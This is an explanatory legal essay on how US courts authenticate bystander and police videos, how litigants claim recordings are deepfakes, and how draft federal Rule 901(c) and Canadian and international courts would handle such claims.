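Child-protection officials in Erie County accused a mother of failing to protect her 14-year-old daughter from sexual abuse by the mother's boyfriend. Their only evidence of the abuse was videos dated 2019. FBI agents had found them on the computer of a man in Syracuse, who said he had hacked into a home security camera and saved parts of what he saw. An FBI agent testified about finding the files. A state investigator testified that the living room matched the one in the videos, and the mother had identified her daughter and boyfriend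 in screenshots. The trial judge admitted the videos, and an intermediate appeals court agreed.

Wilson relied on People v. Patterson (1999), which allows three kinds of testimony: from a witness to the events, from someone who operated, installed or maintained the camera, or from anyone, expert or not, who can establish that the video accurately shows what was in front of it. In Patterson, police had collected a shop's security tape from its owner two weeks after a robbery, and an officer confirmed that it showed the shop's layout. The court had found that foundation inadequate. The county's was weaker, in Wilson's view, for several reasons:

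- The hacker did not testify, and he had chosen the excerpts from a longer feed that nobody recovered.
- About two and a half years passed before the FBI found the files, 65 times as long as the gap in Patterson.
- The FBI agent said he had noticed no tampering, but nobody asked whether he had looked for it or knew how to.
- A matching room does not show that the events in it happened, since a forger can start from real footage.

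Judge Shirley Troutman argued in dissent that the delay affected the videos' weight rather than their admissibility. In the home, police had also found objects seen in the videos and cameras positioned to record the scenes. Judge Madeline Singas added that in one video, dated shortly after the girl had received two vaccinations, the boyfriend asked whether her arm was where she "got her shot". Singas quoted a 2024 ruling by Maryland's highest court that the party offering an exhibit "need not rule out all possibilities that are inconsistent with authenticity". She preferred the draft federal Rule 901(c), which would require the party challenging an exhibit to produce evidence of fabrication first.

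The dissenters' evidence would probably have satisfied Rule 901, because the distinctive-characteristics route covers that sort of detail. Wilson's most persuasive point is that the county could have asked the agent better questions, or sought testimony or a sworn statement from the hacker, but did neither.

Judges also disagree about how much the ruling changed. Wilson described it as an application of Patterson, while Dollinger (2026), a retired judge, wrote in *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York* that it appeared to create a new rule. Troutman's dissent supports Dollinger's reading, because Patterson was decided on a different error and discussed the tape only as guidance for later proceedings.

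In a New York court, a man whom police officers beat can authenticate anonymous footage of the beating by testifying that it is accurate. If the officers killed him, prosecutors can't authenticate the footage just by matching the street and the uniforms. They need testimony from another eyewitness, the camera's operator or someone else who can establish that the recording is accurate.

An online clip can still meet the New York test. In People v. Goldman (2020), the same court upheld the admission of a rap video from YouTube. A friend of the defendant testified that the defendant had invited him to the filming, that he saw the video online soon after it went up, and that he recognised the people in it.

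### Lawsuits against the police

Most lawsuits over police force are in federal court, where Rule 901 is easier to satisfy, but plaintiffs there still sometimes fail to get videos admitted. Florencio Vazquez sued three officers in Allentown, Pennsylvania, saying they had pulled him down the steps of a business and beaten him for several minutes. He had video of the incident, screenshots from it and photographs of his injuries. His lawyer agreed not to call him as a witness when the defense accepted the photographs. The lawyer had not subpoenaed the officers, and they did not attend the trial, so nobody was left to authenticate the video.

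The trial judge at first admitted the video "with great hesitation" because the police had handed it over before trial, but he later excluded it. He also excluded the screenshots because the lawyer's secretary, who had made them, did not testify. He then ruled for the officers without letting the jury decide. In *Vazquez v. City of Allentown*, Judge Greenaway (2017) upheld these rulings for a federal appeals court, writing that when a party hands over an item, that is evidence of its authenticity but does not settle the question. The lawyer had shown the officers the screenshots during questioning before trial but had not asked them to identify themselves in the images.

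Greenaway's opinion is not binding precedent, and the trial judge had found rulings from two other federal appeals courts that seemed to admit a video because the other side had produced it. The trial judge also thought Vazquez had too little evidence even with the video. Still, asking an officer one question, "Is that you?", might have got the footage to the jury.

The law professor Johnson (2025) argues that courts ask for too much under Rule 901, because a party offering an exhibit has to support only its own claims about the exhibit, not every fact that would make it relevant. Under this reading, Vazquez could have offered the footage simply as a video of an arrest. But he would still have needed evidence that the men in it were the officers he was suing, so this reading would probably not have saved his case.

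A plaintiff can also lose the use of a video when the person who filmed it cannot be found. In *Shaquille Griffin v. Richard Bell* (Rovner, 2012), a Chicago pupil sued a police officer who worked as a security supervisor at his school. A friend had filmed two minutes of a 20-to-30-minute struggle but could not be found at the time of trial. The officer argued that the video lacked a foundation and that a short, broken excerpt would mislead the jury. The trial judge excluded the video and stills from it, and the jury found for the officer, according to Justia's *Griffin v. Bell* (2012). The Seventh Circuit affirmed. Because the officer made both arguments, the case is only partial evidence that a filmer's absence is enough to exclude a video.

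When the filmer does testify, the video and the testimony can support each other. A 2015 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana concerns Hudkins, who sued over an officer's use of force. His companion, Davis, announced that he was going to record and then filmed on his phone. Davis testified that the officer kept shouting "stop resisting" at Hudkins even though Hudkins was not resisting, and the judge noted that video footage was consistent with his testimony.

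An authenticated video may also be played to the jury without its sound. In Breah Bedford's suit against the Chicago officer who shoved her, two bystanders' phone videos were especially important because the officer had not switched on his body camera. The jury watched them without sound because the trial judge had excluded the voices of people shouting "Why you slam her like that?" and "She's having a seizure!" The Seventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that these remarks satisfied the hearsay rules, which restrict the use of statements made outside court. It still upheld the exclusion under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence whose unfair effect substantially outweighs its value, according to FindLaw's *Bedford v. DeWitt*.

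The same limits apply to official footage. Los Angeles prosecutors used a woman's recorded statements to get a man's probation revoked, but a court later held that body-camera footage can't replace a witness's testimony, according to LAist's *California Police Body Camera Footage Can't Take The Place Of Witness Testimony*.

### When prosecutors find the clip

Prosecutors must also lay a foundation for the videos they use. Clarke reports in *Sixth Circuit Vacates Firearms Possession Conviction* that the Sixth Circuit vacated a man's conviction for possessing firearms after the government showed jurors an unauthenticated Facebook video that was not in evidence.

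Prosecutors may know little about a clip from social media, as a protest case in Los Angeles shows. Federal officers arrested Jonathon Redondo-Rosales outside a detention centre on 2 August 2025. His lawyers asked the court to exclude video that seemed to come from social media, saying the government had not identified who made, posted or downloaded it. Prosecutors opposed the request in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Opposition to Defendant's Motion in Limine to Exclude Video Evidence* (2025).

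One of the prosecutors, Quealy (2026), later explained in a sworn declaration that the case agent had made the video they gave the court by filming the social-media post with his government phone. A private individual who records protests had shot the original in slow motion. Quealy said the government did not intend to use the agent's version at trial. The agent could have testified only that he filmed a screen. The slow motion also mattered because it can sway viewers' judgments.

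### One clip in three lawsuits

The woman in the earlier example filmed two officers kneeling on a handcuffed man. If he sues them in federal court under Section 1983, the law that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights, his lawyer has to show that the clip records his arrest and those officers.

If the woman testifies, authenticating the clip is easy. She says where she stood, that she filmed on her own phone and that the clip shows what she saw. The officers' lawyer can watch the full recording to see what she cut, and can ask why she posted only 40 of its 95 seconds, which affects the clip's weight.

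The man's lawyer should also keep a chain of custody, the record of who held the file and when. It might have four entries. The woman filmed on 3 June. On 10 June she copied the original by cable to the lawyer's computer, and an assistant calculated its hash. Before trial, a technician found that the jury's copy had the same hash. The technician can certify the match under Rule 902 without coming to court. No hash covers the week from 3 to 10 June, so the woman has to testify about the file's handling in that week, unless her phone digitally signed the file when she filmed. Federal judges usually treat such a gap as affecting how much weight the jury gives the video, not whether the jury can see it.

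If nobody knows who filmed, the man can authenticate the clip himself by testifying that it shows his arrest. He was face down, though, and may not have seen whose knees were on his back. His lawyer should subpoena the officers, ask each under oath to identify himself in the clip, and send them a written request to admit that it is genuine. An officer who wrongly refuses to admit this may have to pay the cost of proving it.

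Body-camera footage from the same arrest would also help, since Rule 901(b) allows comparison with an already authenticated item. A federal judge would probably admit the anonymous clip on this evidence, though a lawyer who prepared as badly as Vazquez's could still fail to get it admitted.

The hardest case is when the woman has deleted her post, nobody can find her, and only a blurry repost survives. The officers can object that it isn't the original. Rule 1003 treats an accurate duplicate like the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or it would be unfair to use the copy. A platform's compression may have removed details, and whoever reposted the clip may have cut it. Rule 1004 still allows other evidence of a recording's content when all the originals are lost, as long as the party offering it did not lose or destroy them in bad faith. The man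 had no control over the woman's phone, so he should meet that condition.

He still has to connect the repost to his arrest. A friend who saw the woman's post that evening could testify that the repost matches it, much as the witness in Goldman did. The UNC School of Government's *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence* (2026) describes North Carolina cases in which courts accepted photographs of text messages, one because a participant testified about the exchange and another because the woman who took the photograph had seen the messages on her husband's phone.

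A Rule 902 certificate would add little here. The committee note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* gives the example of a certified printout of a web page. Even if the certificate proves that the page is authentic, the other side can still dispute who put a statement on the page. Similarly, a certificate about the repost could prove that a platform displayed the video on a certain day, but not that the officers did what it shows.

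In the Sacramento News & Review's *Exhibits, lies and videotape*, a forensics expert says that videos uploaded to social media are impossible to authenticate. That may be true of laboratory analysis, because compression destroys many of the traces examiners look for, but in court a witness can authenticate a poor copy without any analysis. The more likely problem is how much the video can prove. If compression has blurred the officers' knees, jurors may believe the clip is real and still not know how much pressure the officers used.

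### Why similar videos get different treatment

*Video's Day in Court*, the University of Colorado Visual Evidence Lab's report from an April 2025 workshop of judges, lawyers and researchers, gives examples of the lack of clear guidelines that Ristovska described for storing, presenting and using video in court. The problem is large because about 80% of criminal cases included video evidence by 2016, according to a Justice Department estimate cited in the report.

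In 2024 a judge in Washington State barred an AI-enhanced video after asking whether experts generally accepted the technique. A year earlier, an AI-enhanced recording had played a key part in a Florida conviction, but nobody in that case raised the tests for expert evidence. The two judges may not have disagreed, because judges normally rule on the objections that lawyers make. A defendant's protection against details invented by AI can therefore depend on whether the defense lawyer knows to object.

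Judges also have trouble seeing the videos that other courts ruled on. The federal courts' online system holds written filings but not video exhibits. Courts and police keep those on separate servers, in cloud services, and on DVDs and VHS tapes, and no readily available database covers them. A judge can read that another court excluded a shaky clip of an arrest but usually can't watch it to compare it with the clip in the current case. In the M.S. case, the trial court ordered the videos destroyed a month after the mother sought to appeal to the state's highest court, whose judges then had to argue about footage that no longer existed.

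Even judges who watch the same recording may disagree about what it shows. Sabatino (2026), writing about appeals courts, recommends uniform rules for submitting recordings and citing them in briefs. The Colorado report proposes training for judges and a shared database in which each court or agency would control access to its own videos. It also recommends that lawyers disclose AI enhancement in advance. It suggests jury instructions on how to evaluate video, but notes that earlier instructions of this kind have had mixed results.

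The report is a set of proposals from a one-day meeting and did not count how often courts treat similar clips differently. Without a searchable collection of exhibits, nobody can easily make that count. The report is also cautious about making authentication harder, noting that some legal experts think this could do more harm than good. Under a stricter standard, a plaintiff suing the police might have to pay an expert to confirm what a passer-by saw.

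## Claims in court that a recording is a deepfake

A litigant can try to discredit a recording by claiming that AI made or altered it. Lawyers call this the deepfake defence, although plaintiffs use it too. Judges have to decide how much evidence the challenger must produce, and how much proof of authenticity the other side must then provide. If an unsupported claim is enough, a city can force a plaintiff to hire an expert just by alleging a deepfake. But if even a well-supported claim doesn't require the other side to provide more proof, a forged clip of an officer can reach the jury on the forger's testimony alone.

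### What 931 federal judges reported

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked all federal trial judges whether a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording in their court as a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published the results in its May agenda book. Of the 931 judges who replied, 15 had seen such a challenge. In 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen one, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges. Nine of the 13 district and magistrate judges in this group said the challenges arose in civil cases.

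The response rate was 45%. If the judges who didn't reply had the same experience, about 33 of roughly 2,070 federal trial judges have heard a deepfake challenge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) put the figure of 15 in its subheading, and the committee cited it as a reason not to act yet. But the survey leaves out a good deal:

- Judges could report only objections, and nobody objects to a fake that everyone believes. In the Texas case where an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment, the docket contains no ruling on authenticity. The committee heard of the case because one judge mentioned it in a survey response, according to Brinsa.
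- State judges, who hear most criminal cases and nearly all family disputes, did not take part.
- A claim of fakery can do its damage before a judge hears it. A lawyer may turn down a client because he expects an expensive fight over the only clip.
- The judges counted challenges from 2024 and 2025, and realistic video with sound became cheap only towards the end of that period.

Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County, California, told NBC News that she knew of no place where courts could record the deepfakes they encounter, and that she thought deepfakes were much more common in court than public reports suggest.

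The survey is better evidence of how judges would respond to a claim that a recording is fabricated. Among judges who had never faced such a claim, 82% would require some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

### Who calls footage fake in court

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, described recent cases in an April 2026 memo. No city or officer in those cases called a bystander's video a deepfake. Where police footage was in dispute, the person it had been used against was challenging it.

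DeMissie v. Ford, a 2026 case in Nevada, began with a struggle between the plaintiff and a Las Vegas casino's security staff. The plaintiff claimed that someone had inserted speech into both the casino's surveillance footage and the police body-camera video, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's footage. A police systems administrator swore that the department could not add audio or video to a recording. The casino's owner submitted a forensic analyst's report concluding that its files were authentic. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim.

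The plaintiff offered nothing to rebut the administrator. In 2018, Josh Mitchell found that an attacker could alter footage on several makers' body cameras without leaving a sign. If the Las Vegas police used one of those models, the plaintiff could have cited this finding as a first step, but it would not have shown that anyone had altered this footage.

In Bryan v. City of Philadelphia (2026), a man alleged that generative AI had manipulated the body-camera video of his arrest. The court resolved his lawsuit on other grounds, including that he had filed some claims too late. In R. v. Medow (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee reports in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that Canada's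 new guidance for judges refers to this ruling.

Litigants have also submitted actual deepfakes as evidence. In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a 2025 housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness whose mouth movements didn't match her words. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine recording of the same woman, concluded that AI had made them and dismissed the case as a penalty. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account depended on features that only an iPhone 15 or later has. The judge was also suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them.

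These cases were fairly easy, because either the challenger had almost no evidence or the fake was poor. Burnley v. Valentin, a 2026 case in Virginia, was closer. The defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake of his voice. After a hearing, the judge found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Capra objected that a good voice clone would fool such a witness.

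### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023. In November 2024 it considered a proposal by Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, an expert on electronic evidence, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025). The draft Rule 901(c) before the committee that month covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The committee has since narrowed the draft to generative AI. It has not published the rule for comment, but has kept the text ready in case deepfake claims become common.

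The May 2026 draft that Furman sent to the parent committee has these steps:

1. **Notice.** The challenger tells the other parties, reasonably early and normally before trial, that it intends to present evidence of fabrication.
2. **Initial showing.** The challenger presents evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Without this, the judge applies the ordinary Rule 901 standard and the claim goes no further.
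3. **Proof of authenticity.** If the challenger makes the initial showing, the party offering the item has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the judge excludes it.
4. **The jury.** If the judge admits the item, the challenger may still present evidence to the jury that it is fake.

The largest change is to how much proof of authenticity is required. Under the ordinary standard, a judge who thinks a clip has a 30% chance of being genuine may still have to admit it, but after an initial showing that the clip may be fake, the same judge would have to exclude it.

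The draft covers footage from both the public and the police, including footage that a department authenticates with a written certificate. Someone the police arrest could therefore challenge a body-camera recording, but would struggle to make the initial showing without access to the department's original file and logs.

The draft rule covers only items that generative AI allegedly made or altered. A staged beating, a misleading cut or a false caption would stay under the ordinary standard. One committee member asked whether the rule should cover other ways of making a deepfake, and Capra replied that other fakes are much easier to detect. He also worried that a rule for every kind of fake would unsettle established law, such as the law on social-media evidence.

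Even the narrower wording is unclear. Its definition covers a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content, and a committee member said he couldn't tell from reading this what it covered. The definition might include software that sharpens a dark video by inventing detail, so if a supporter enhanced a bystander's clip this way, the clip could be challenged. It would be safer for the bystander's lawyer to offer the untouched file.

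### A city challenges a bystander's clip

Suppose the man two officers knelt on sues the city, and his lawyer wants to show jurors the woman's clip. The city gives notice that it will call the clip a deepfake. Under the draft, the judge would first look at what evidence the city has that the clip is fake.

| What the city offers | Is it enough for the initial showing? |
|---|---|
| Its lawyer's statement that anyone can now fake such a clip | No, because the committee's draft note rules out a broad claim |
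| Online comments saying that the clip looks like AI | Almost certainly not |
| A jump in the picture | Probably not alone, because a cut or a dropped frame also causes jumps |
| A detector's score with nobody to explain it | Doubtful, unless the city can show how often the tool flags genuine phone video |
| An expert who explains why the shadows are physically impossible | Probably |
| An officer's sworn statement that he never knelt on the man | Disputed |
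| Body-camera footage of the same minute in which nobody kneels | Yes |

The officer's sworn statement matters most, because any officer can make one. At the committee's May meeting, Furman suggested that a defendant might meet the standard fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that a judge would still have to find the statement sufficient, and that simply claiming the video was fake would not be enough.

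The draft's wording gives some support to both of them. "Sufficient to support a finding" is the same lenient test that the woman has to meet under the ordinary rule, so if jurors could believe the officer, his denial would seem to be enough. But the judge has to find evidence that generative AI fabricated the recording, and "I never did that" doesn't mention AI. Unless the committee settles this point, an officer willing to lie under oath could force whoever offers the clip to meet the harder standard of proof in every case that depends on a bystander's recording. The risk of a perjury charge would deter only some officers.

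If the city makes its initial showing, the man's lawyer has to find more evidence, and the best source is probably the woman's phone. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article Capra reproduces in his memo, checks where a photograph sits in the camera roll, which app created it, and whether location data and file numbering agree. A forger can easily copy a video onto a phone, but making all of those records agree is much harder. Daniel says an experienced examiner can often find traces even when someone has filmed a fake playing on a monitor.

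Such an examination costs money, and the woman would have to hand over a device that holds her messages, contacts and other recordings. A bystander who films federal agents every week could expose other people by agreeing. A signed record or a stranger's matching clip would be less intrusive. The lawyer can also give the judge a newsroom's notes on how its reporters verified the clip, since most evidence rules don't apply when a judge is deciding whether to admit evidence. Asking a chatbot would be nearly useless. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave three leading chatbots Sora videos without watermarks, they failed to recognise 78% to 95% of them as AI-generated.

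### Is the woman's word enough?

The draft note would make it harder to authenticate a recording than the text of the rule does. Under the note, testimony from a witness with knowledge satisfies the ordinary Rule 901 standard, but it will not usually prove that a challenged item is more likely than not authentic, because the witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine.

That reason applies to the witness in Burnley, who recognised a voice, and to a friend who recognises the man's face in a clip posted online. It doesn't apply to the woman who says she stood on the pavement and filmed the officers herself, because nobody can fool her into thinking she filmed a scene she didn't. She could be lying, or someone could have altered the file after she recorded it, but a judge can test the first possibility through cross-examination and the second by comparing the clip with the file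 on her phone.

Even in doubtful cases, her testimony may be stronger evidence than the note suggests. Suppose the illustrative detector, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, has flagged her clip. The flag divides the odds that the clip is genuine by 0.9/0.05, or 18. If a person is four times as likely to give such testimony when the clip is genuine as when it is fake, the flag and the testimony together divide the odds by 18/4, or 4.5.

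If 5% of comparable clips are fake, the odds that her clip is genuine start at 19 to 1 and fall to about 4.2 to 1, an 81% chance, so the clip is admissible. If 30% are fake, the odds start at 2.3 to 1 and fall to about 0.5 to 1, a 34% chance, and the judge should exclude it. The clip stops being admissible when more than about 18% of comparable clips are fake.

The note is therefore right only if fakes are fairly common among clips that somebody swears to have filmed. Nobody has measured how common they are, but they are presumably rarer than on social media, because offering fabricated evidence in court is a crime and the witness has to answer questions about the clip. A note that distinguished a person who made a recording from a person who merely recognises someone in it would address voice clones without penalising bystanders.

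### What lawyers may tell the jury

A city may find it easier not to challenge the clip before trial and instead to tell jurors that they can no longer trust video. The committee's note treats such arguments as a matter for existing rules and cites two cases.

In United States v. Peterson (2019), a defendant wanted to show jurors how easy it was to fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision because the defendant had not tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in his case. On that reasoning, a city's lawyer could not generate a fake arrest video in front of the jury just to make the woman's clip look doubtful.

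Lee v. City of Troy (2021) is closer to a case about filming the police, because the defendant was a city. Defence counsel told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". A federal court in New York set aside the judgment for the defence, holding that lawyers may not make remarks "so unsupported by the record as to affect the integrity of the trial". By then the plaintiff had already lost in front of a jury that had heard the accusation, and would have got nothing without the money and patience to continue after the verdict.

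Other judges have been more permissive. In State v. Amyda (2026), an Iowa man accused of sexual abuse said that a video of the act might be a deepfake, and his lawyer argued at trial, without evidence, that it was fake. The state's court of appeals upheld the decision to admit the video, writing that "bare conjecture is not enough", but said the jury could consider the possibility of a deepfake when deciding how much weight to give the video. In United States v. Martinez (2026), a federal judge in California refused a defendant's request to inspect wiretap equipment but left him free to tell jurors that the recordings were fabricated. Capra wrote that a rule like 901(c) should keep such bare arguments from the jury. The draft's text deals only with admission, though, so this would depend on judges following the note.

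A plaintiff's lawyer who expects this tactic can ask the judge before trial to forbid any suggestion, without evidence, that the recording is fake. Peterson and the Troy case are good authority for the request.

### For and against acting now

Committee members agree that an unsupported claim that a recording is fake should not succeed, but they disagree about whether the problem is serious enough to need a new rule.

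Furman argued in May that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors. Capra added that judges will get better at spotting fakes because they handle many cases, while most jurors serve only once. He argued that under the current standard, a party facing strong evidence that its video is fake can still get it before the jury by calling a witness who recognises the people in it. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned in its comments on Rule 707 that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene, much as officers have planted contraband.

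Delay matters because the committee works slowly. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, law professor Rebecca Delfino criticised an earlier decision to wait, saying it would leave judges without tools for at least three to five years. She wanted judges rather than juries to decide authenticity, and said the committee had dismissed the idea "out of hand". The current draft partly adopts her idea by having the judge decide once a challenger has made the initial showing. Delfino also persuaded the committee to limit the rule to generative AI.

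Those who want to wait before adopting a special rule point out that courts have always dealt with forgeries and that presenting one is a crime. Elizabeth Shapiro, for the Justice Department, feared that such a rule would encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, delaying trials and forcing the government to hire experts routinely. She expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice. She also asked how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra replied that a judge could consider evidence beyond the recording itself, such as which device it came from. Another member worried that the rule would treat prosecutors and defendants unequally.

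The law professor Ed Cheng sees no need for any deepfake rule. If fakes become common, he argues, jurors will learn to distrust recordings in general and rely on the person who presents them. Psychologists have shown that eyewitnesses are less reliable than people think, but courts mostly deal with this through cross-examination and expert testimony. Capra answered that fakes would deceive many jurors before they adjusted, and that if jurors discount all videos equally, they will stop distinguishing genuine ones from fabricated ones.

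The future Cheng describes would not be so bad for a bystander who testifies, because jurors would judge her clip largely by whether they believe her. It would be much worse if the person who made the clip were anonymous or dead. The Texas indictment is also a reason not to rely on criminal law alone, since the prospect of punishment didn't stop the informant.

The case for a new rule is weaker if its main purpose is to stop baseless deepfake claims. The courts in DeMissie, Amyda and Medow rejected such claims without one, and most of the judges in the survey would ask for an initial showing anyway. The main exception is the New York court's decision in Matter of M.S. Capra told the committee that draft Rule 901(c) would have changed that result, and Judge Singas said in her dissent that the mother's deepfake theory had no evidence behind it. However, judges can't easily exclude a recording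 under the current federal rules when the challenger has strong evidence that it is fake and the other side has a plausible witness. An officer facing a well-made forgery needs judges to be able to do so.

Draft Rule 901(c) has not moved forward since May. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, LCJ, a group of corporations and defence lawyers, asked the October symposium to consider first whether draft Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary. The committee heard its expert panel in Boston on 15 October, and five days later Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as a working draft. Law360 attributes the wider delay to worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

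The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Furman said that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before 1 December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Until then, a bystander's clip that a city challenges in federal court will usually reach the jury if the bystander testifies, however good the city's evidence is.

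### State courts, Canada and The Hague

American states are trying several approaches. In January 2025, the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *URE Committee Agenda and materials* (2025) listed the state's Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft". Capra's memo also mentions policy work in New York, California and Texas. Louisiana has instead required lawyers, since August 2025, to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A lawyer there who wants to use an anonymous clip of an arrest would be wise to look for the person who filmed it and keep a record of the search.

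The National Center for State Courts, which advises state judges, has published a short, nonbinding guide. It suggests that judges ask where the item came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and what other evidence supports it. A plaintiff's lawyer who can answer these questions about the woman's clip probably has most of what the federal draft would require.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, issued updated guidance on AI and digital evidence in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). According to Lee, the guidance does not bind judges and creates no new test. It asks them to apply the existing law on authentication, reliability, weight, chain of custody and the right to cross-examine. It warns about fabricated evidence and about false claims of fabrication, which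 it calls the "deepfake defence". It says judges should not accept a claim that evidence is a deepfake merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it outright, but should decide it on the rest of the evidence, without speculation.

The Canadian approach resembles the initial showing in the American federal draft but lacks the draft's higher standard of proof. Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act requires evidence capable of supporting a finding that an electronic document is what it purports to be, which is close to the ordinary Rule 901 test. A well-supported challenge to a bystander's clip in a Canadian court would therefore mostly affect how much weight the judge or jury gives it. This is better than the American draft for the person who filmed, but worse for an officer shown in a convincing fake. Canadian judges already have this guidance, while American federal judges have no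 comparable text in force.

At the International Criminal Court, judges decide the facts without a jury. They can admit evidence after weighing its value against any unfairness to the accused, and decide later how much to rely on it. A rule meant to keep fakes from jurors would be of little use there, and a baseless claim that a recording is fake is less likely to mislead professional judges. The delay and expense that *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* describes would remain, because prosecutors may still feel obliged to call experts to answer a commander's claim. Requiring the commander to first present some evidence of fakery would reduce that burden.

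Such a requirement would matter to people who film soldiers or police abroad, because the International Criminal Court often uses recordings by strangers who can't safely testify. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based heavily on videos of executions from social media. Gunmen killed him in 2021, before any trial where his lawyers could have argued that the videos were fake.
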